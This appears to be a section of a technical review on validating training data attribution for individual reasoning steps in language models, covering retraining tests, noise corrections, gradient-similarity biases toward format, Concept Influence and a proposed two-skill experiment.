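An influence score predicts how a step's log-probability would change if the training data changed, so the most direct check is to change the data and retrain the model. Researchers mainly do this by removing the highest-ranked documents, training on random subsets, or planting a source that should score highly. They designed these tests for whole responses, and all three are harder to run on a single step.

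### Removal, random subsets and planted sources

In a removal test, the analyst retrains the model without, say, the 100 highest-ranked documents, and again without 100 random ones. If the step's log-probability falls much further in the first case, the top documents matter as a group. The test doesn't show which of them mattered, and it leaves the rest of the ranking unchecked. *Rewriting History* (2025) uses less compute by editing the data at an intermediate checkpoint and continuing training from there. Removing relevant documents this way suppressed learning, but the model keeps whatever it learned from them before the checkpoint.

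The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests an attribution method's whole ranking of training documents. To compute it, the analyst trains a model on each of many random halves of the training set and records the log-probability each model gives a test text. The attribution method predicts each log-probability by adding up the scores of the documents in that half. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual log-probabilities, averaged over many test texts. Two random halves of a large training set differ in thousands of documents, so a method can get a good LDS and still misrank the one document that matters most for a step.

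Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show how retraining noise lowers this score. Let $\lambda$ be the variance between runs on the same subset, divided by the variance between subsets. If the analyst averages $R$ runs per subset, a true correlation of $\rho$ appears as

$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda / R}}.$$

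The median $\lambda$ was 3.43 for a small image classifier, 0.19 for a BERT model that matches questions to sentences, and 0.39 for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. For the image classifier, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.24 with one run per subset and 0.39 with five. The noise lowers the correlation however many subsets are tested.

Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it, which reproduces the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings. This still takes a lot of compute. Their GPT-2 data comes from 8,000 fine-tuning runs, 20 for each of 400 subsets. On that data, EK-FAC averaged over ten models had an LDS of 0.464 for losses on whole documents.

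One way to check an attribution method is to plant a document in the training data and see whether the method traces the relevant output back to it. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* does this with invented facts and one-token answers. The test is only fair if the model learned from the planted document, and confirming that takes another training run without it.

A failed test doesn't always mean the scores are wrong, because influence scores approximate a local effect, not the effect of actually removing training data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) advises deciding which quantity the scores are meant to predict before choosing a test.

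### Small effects and noisy retraining

Suppose a document adds 0.02 to the log-probability of each of 25 steps, and retraining noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on each step, independently. Over the whole response, the effect and the noise are both 0.5. On one step, the effect is only a fifth of the noise, so $\lambda$ is 25 times larger than for the whole response. If a document instead adds 0.5 to a single step and nothing to the others, its effect is five times the noise on that step but only equal to the noise over the whole response. Single-step tests are therefore hardest for documents that help a little on every step, as documents that teach general procedures probably would.

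Smaller effects take many more runs to detect. If a step's log-probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, detecting a drop of 0.05 at twice its standard error takes 128 runs with the document and 128 without it. Detecting a drop of 0.5 takes only two of each. Removing groups of documents large enough to have a clear effect therefore makes sense, even when the aim is to check scores for single documents.

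*Signal and Noise* (2025) measures noise between runs by training several models with different seeds and comparing their final results. When that would take too much compute, it uses the variation among the last few checkpoints of one run. This checkpoint variation would give a rough idea of whether a step can be tested, but it presumably misses differences that last throughout a run, such as one model learning a method that another doesn't.

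An average can also hide such differences. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that attribution should predict the whole distribution of outputs across training runs. For example, half the runs might give a step a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1 when a certain worksheet is left out of the training data, while every run might give it 0.5 when the worksheet is included. The average is 0.5 in both cases, even though the worksheet changed the step's probability in every run.

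A retrained model may never write the step, so the analyst has to measure the step's log-probability given the saved prefix. This measurement matches an attribution score computed with the prefix held fixed. To check a total effect, the analyst has to sample new traces and count how often they contain that kind of step.

### Do gradient scores follow form or content?

A document can make a step more likely because it teaches the same skill or because it has the same layout. In most datasets, skill and layout vary together. In September 2026, Kim and colleagues varied them separately, treating 64 examples from each combination of benchmark and format as one dataset. They found that gradient similarity followed the answer format.

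Individual gradients are noisy, so the average cosine between two datasets was divided by the geometric mean of the average cosines within each. For example, if the average cosine is 0.08 between the datasets and 0.20 within each, the corrected value is 0.40. Datasets from different benchmarks in the same format had corrected values of about 0.40. Datasets that shared neither benchmark nor kind of format had values near zero, and sharing only the benchmark made almost no difference.

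The pattern held for models with 1 to 13 billion parameters from four families, and from early pretraining checkpoints to finished chat models. It also appeared in the data that LESS selected from a pool of 270,000 examples. When the target was MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, examples with letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selected data as in the pool. When the target had worked reasoning, chain-of-thought answers were 2.4 times as common in the selected data as in the pool.

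Kim and colleagues conclude that high gradient similarity doesn't imply that the tasks are related. They also note that training on examples in the right format often improves benchmark scores. An attribution score that tracks format can therefore correctly predict which examples improve benchmark scores and still be poor evidence of where a skill came from. The experiment used gradients of fine-tuning answers without a curvature correction, so it may overstate the problem for EK-FAC and for pretraining documents.

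One example in *LoRIF* suggests that the quality of the approximation matters too. For a question about group theory, LoGRA, an earlier gradient method, gave its top rank to a request for Wonder Woman's Amazon Prime password. The two responses have little in common except that both start by thinking aloud with "Okay". LoRIF, which can keep more detail from each gradient, ranked a problem about matrices first.

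### A controlled test with retraining

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked what influence functions find in pretraining data. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, in three stages:

1. Remove every sentence with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a mention of both parts of a fact.
2. Train one model on all the data and one on the filtered data. Keep only the test sentences that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
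3. Check whether the sentences from the first stage rank highly for those test sentences.

They ranked training sentences by the difference between their influence on a correct test sentence and on a nearly identical wrong one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". This table shows the largest share of the top ten that had the target property, for the best method in each case:

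| Property | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are few" and similar phrases | 86% |
| Word order in questions | up to 51% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | up to 51% |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 30% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain corpus | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, was best for all the grammatical properties, and TrackStar for facts. Plain gradient similarity was always the weakest. Keyword search found reflexives perfectly but was worse than the best gradient method in most other cases.

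Many of the other high-ranking sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Sindlinger and colleagues didn't retrain a model without these sentences, but they describe a similar study that did, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. It found that removing this kind of indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences.

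The results were less encouraging for facts. On Wikipedia, 66% of the texts in K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two entities in the fact, and only 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to dividing by the size of the gradient, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

The effect of filtering on individual facts was also hard to isolate. Filtering lowered accuracy on facts with enough support in the data by only 3.7 points for the mixed corpus and 3.2 for Wikipedia. The filtered models lost 52 and 261 facts respectively, so the small net drops imply that they gained about 30 and 160 others. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute some gains to competition between answer options, but they trained only one model per condition, so some of the facts that seemed to depend on the removed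 sentences may have been lost by chance.

### Why short, standard steps are especially exposed

A step such as "3 * 7 = 21" is mostly formatting, and its most specific token, "21", has a smaller gradient because the model is confident in it. Much of the remaining gradient comes from the choice to write an equation at all. Splitting training documents into lines and normalising each line's gradient could make this worse, because isolated equations would gain weight as the "Buenos Aires" fragment did.

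The contrast that Sindlinger and colleagues used should help here. Instead of scoring the step alone, the analyst can score

$$f = \log p(s^{+} \mid c) - \log p(s^{-} \mid c),$$

where $s^{+}$ is the original step and $s^{-}$ is an alternative with the same layout. In an invented example, a page of neat divisions scores +0.10 on "3 * 7 = 21" and +0.09 on "3 * 7 = 28", leaving only 0.01. A multiplication table scores +0.20 and −0.15, leaving 0.35.

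What the score measures depends on the alternative used for comparison. Comparing with "3 * 7 = 28" isolates knowledge of the product, while comparing with "3 + 7 = 10" isolates the choice to multiply. In the grammar tests, the contrast was essential for reflexives and for words such as "anymore", but it changed little for the other properties. Nobody seems to have tried this contrast on reasoning steps.

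### Concept Influence

Kowal and colleagues offer a different reply to the problem of form with Concept Influence, which traces a concept instead of a particular text. It replaces the log-probability in the influence formula with

$$f_v(\theta) = v \cdot a(x; \theta),$$

where $a(x;\theta)$ is the list of activations that the model produces at one layer for a test text $x$, and $v$ is a direction that represents the concept. The rest of the calculation stays the same. To trace the decision to start inside the parentheses, for instance, $v$ might be a direction that separates traces that do so from traces that don't. "3 * 7 = 21" and "3 times 7 is 21" could then lead to the same documents.

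In their main experiment, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmful and half ordinary: offensive opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mathematical mistakes. They ranked the examples by their influence on an "evil" direction, removed the highest-ranked ones, retrained, and had another language model rate the results. Concept Influence beat standard influence functions on all four datasets. Training only on the top-ranked insecure code raised the evil score from about 1 to about 10.

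On a real set of chat data, the result was less clear. Concept Influence did better than standard influence functions when the model trained on more than 10% of the data, but slightly worse, though within the margin of error, when the share was very small. The best method was much simpler and scored each training example by how strongly it activated the direction, without any gradients. A model trained on the 5% of the data that this method rated safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all of it, and its evil score was 0.8 instead of 2.3.

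Concept Influence takes about as long as standard influence functions, while the simple filter is much faster. But the filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes, which look nothing like the evil behaviour they produced. Concept Influence did better on these, so the gradients seem to help when the training data doesn't resemble the behaviour.

Applying this approach to reasoning steps requires a good direction. If every trace used to find the direction has the same layout, the direction may represent that layout instead of the operation. The analyst should therefore build it from steps that share an operation but differ in format. Concept scores also don't add up to the influence on a response's log-probability, and a stronger concept doesn't guarantee that the model writes the step. These experiments measured a trait across many responses, which is much broader than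 one line of arithmetic.

### Influence that changes during training

Even an accurate score at the end of training can mislead about how a model learned a step. Lee et al. showed this with a small network that learned the features of animals and plants. It learned to tell animals from plants first, then mammals from birds. Training on "dog" helped with "sparrow" during the first stage and hurt during the second. When they retrained the network without "dog", the loss on "sparrow" followed a similar pattern. They also removed examples for only short periods, which had the largest effect when the influence score peaked.

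In the Pythia language models, the influence between tokens that continue a repeated pattern began to rise after about 128 training steps, peaked around step 30,000 and then fell. Opening and closing brackets and similar marks at first helped the model predict each other, but soon made each other harder to predict. These results are averages over kinds of token in ordinary text, so the timing for reasoning steps is unknown.

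The mathematics shows why a final score can miss the most important period. Lee et al. use the covariance scores from Bayesian influence functions. If a share $\pi$ of the sampled versions of the model starts inside the parentheses and the rest work from left to right, part of the covariance is

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_z\,\Delta_s,$$

where $\Delta_z$ and $\Delta_s$ are the differences in average loss between the two methods on the training text and on the step. With differences of 2 and 3, this part is 1.5 when the methods are equally common. Once 99% of the versions start inside the parentheses, it is only 0.06. A worksheet that helped cause the change could look almost irrelevant by then. This treats training as an idealised Bayesian process, and Lee et al. acknowledge that the link to ordinary training is still incomplete.

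A score from one checkpoint therefore estimates only what more training on a document would do at that point, which is another reason to keep a separate score for each checkpoint. To check a peak in the scores, analysts could resume training from the checkpoint just before it, leaving out the suspected documents for that period only.

### The two-skill test

A decisive experiment would train a model on two invented skills, each described in separate documents, then ask questions that require using one skill and then the other. If influence scores work for individual steps, they should predict which step fails when the documents for one skill are left out of training.

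Existing datasets provide most of what is needed. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses 500 invented people in five groups of 100, with 20 relations that each link a person to someone in the next group. The questions combine several relations, but the model answers without writing out its reasoning. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (Yao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to write the intermediate entity before the answer. The model could then answer questions whose facts it had seen only separately, as this test requires.

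The experiment could run as follows:

1. Give the relations made-up names, such as "zell" and "prand". Choose ten for testing, in five pairs, and one as a control. Use the other nine for worked examples.
2. Write documents of ten facts, each about a single relation. State every fact once as a sentence, as in "Jennifer's zell is Robert", and once in a table. This gives 80 documents per relation, with the same mix of formats for each.
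3. Write worked traces for questions that use only the nine other relations. There are 24,300 possible questions, enough to teach the model to write out its steps without revealing the tested facts.
4. Train GPT-2 small from scratch with ten random seeds. Ask questions such as "Who is the prand of the zell of Jennifer?", and save the correct traces. Reverse the order of the relations in half the questions, so that a method can't succeed just by giving first steps higher scores.
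5. Score every document on each step separately, at several checkpoints, using log-odds. Do the same with keyword search and plain gradient similarity, and record all the predictions before retraining.
6. Retrain without the documents for each tested relation in turn, and once without those for the control. Use ten seeds each time, and fill the gap with documents about a spare relation in the same formats. With the original models, this makes 120 runs.
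7. Give the retrained models the saved prefixes and measure the log-probability of each step. Also measure the name at the end of the step on its own, because the models may stumble over an unfamiliar word such as "zell".

Without the right documents, a model has to guess among about 100 people, so the log-probability of the correct name should fall by about 4.6. For a question that needs "zell" first and "prand" second, the results might look like this:

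| Documents removed | Drop in step 1 | Drop in step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zell | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Prand | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Control | 0.1 | 0.1 |

One number summarises the pattern. If $\Delta_{A,k}$ is the drop in step $k$ after removing the documents for skill $A$, then

$$D = (\Delta_{A,1} - \Delta_{A,2}) - (\Delta_{B,1} - \Delta_{B,2}).$$

Here $D$ is 9.0. The analyst can also compute $D$ from the predicted drops. Scores that reflect only the format would give a $D$ near zero, because both steps and both sets of documents have the same layouts. The predicted drops needn't match the actual drops in size, since influence functions describe small changes and removing a whole skill is a large one. But the scores should match each relation to the right step. Random guessing would do this for all ten relations about once in 1,000 attempts.

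The retrained models should also write their own traces. A model that never learned "zell" will probably name the wrong person in the first step, then correctly give that person's prand. Its final answer will be wrong even though the second skill still works, so the analyst can't tell from accuracy alone which step failed. The analyst should also check that the result doesn't depend on the rule for dividing traces into steps.

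Naming someone's zell requires memory more than reasoning. A harder version could replace the relations with invented rules, such as a way to transform strings of letters, and test those rules on strings that don't appear in the documents. Removing only the tables, or only the sentences, would show how the scores are affected when sources can replace each other.

No published study appears to have run this whole test, although several have done parts of it. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) comes closest to doing the retraining part. It trained a model on data in which certain facts never served as the second link in a question, and the model then failed only on questions that needed those facts in that position. But the model wrote no intermediate steps, and the experiment didn't compute influence scores to predict the failure.
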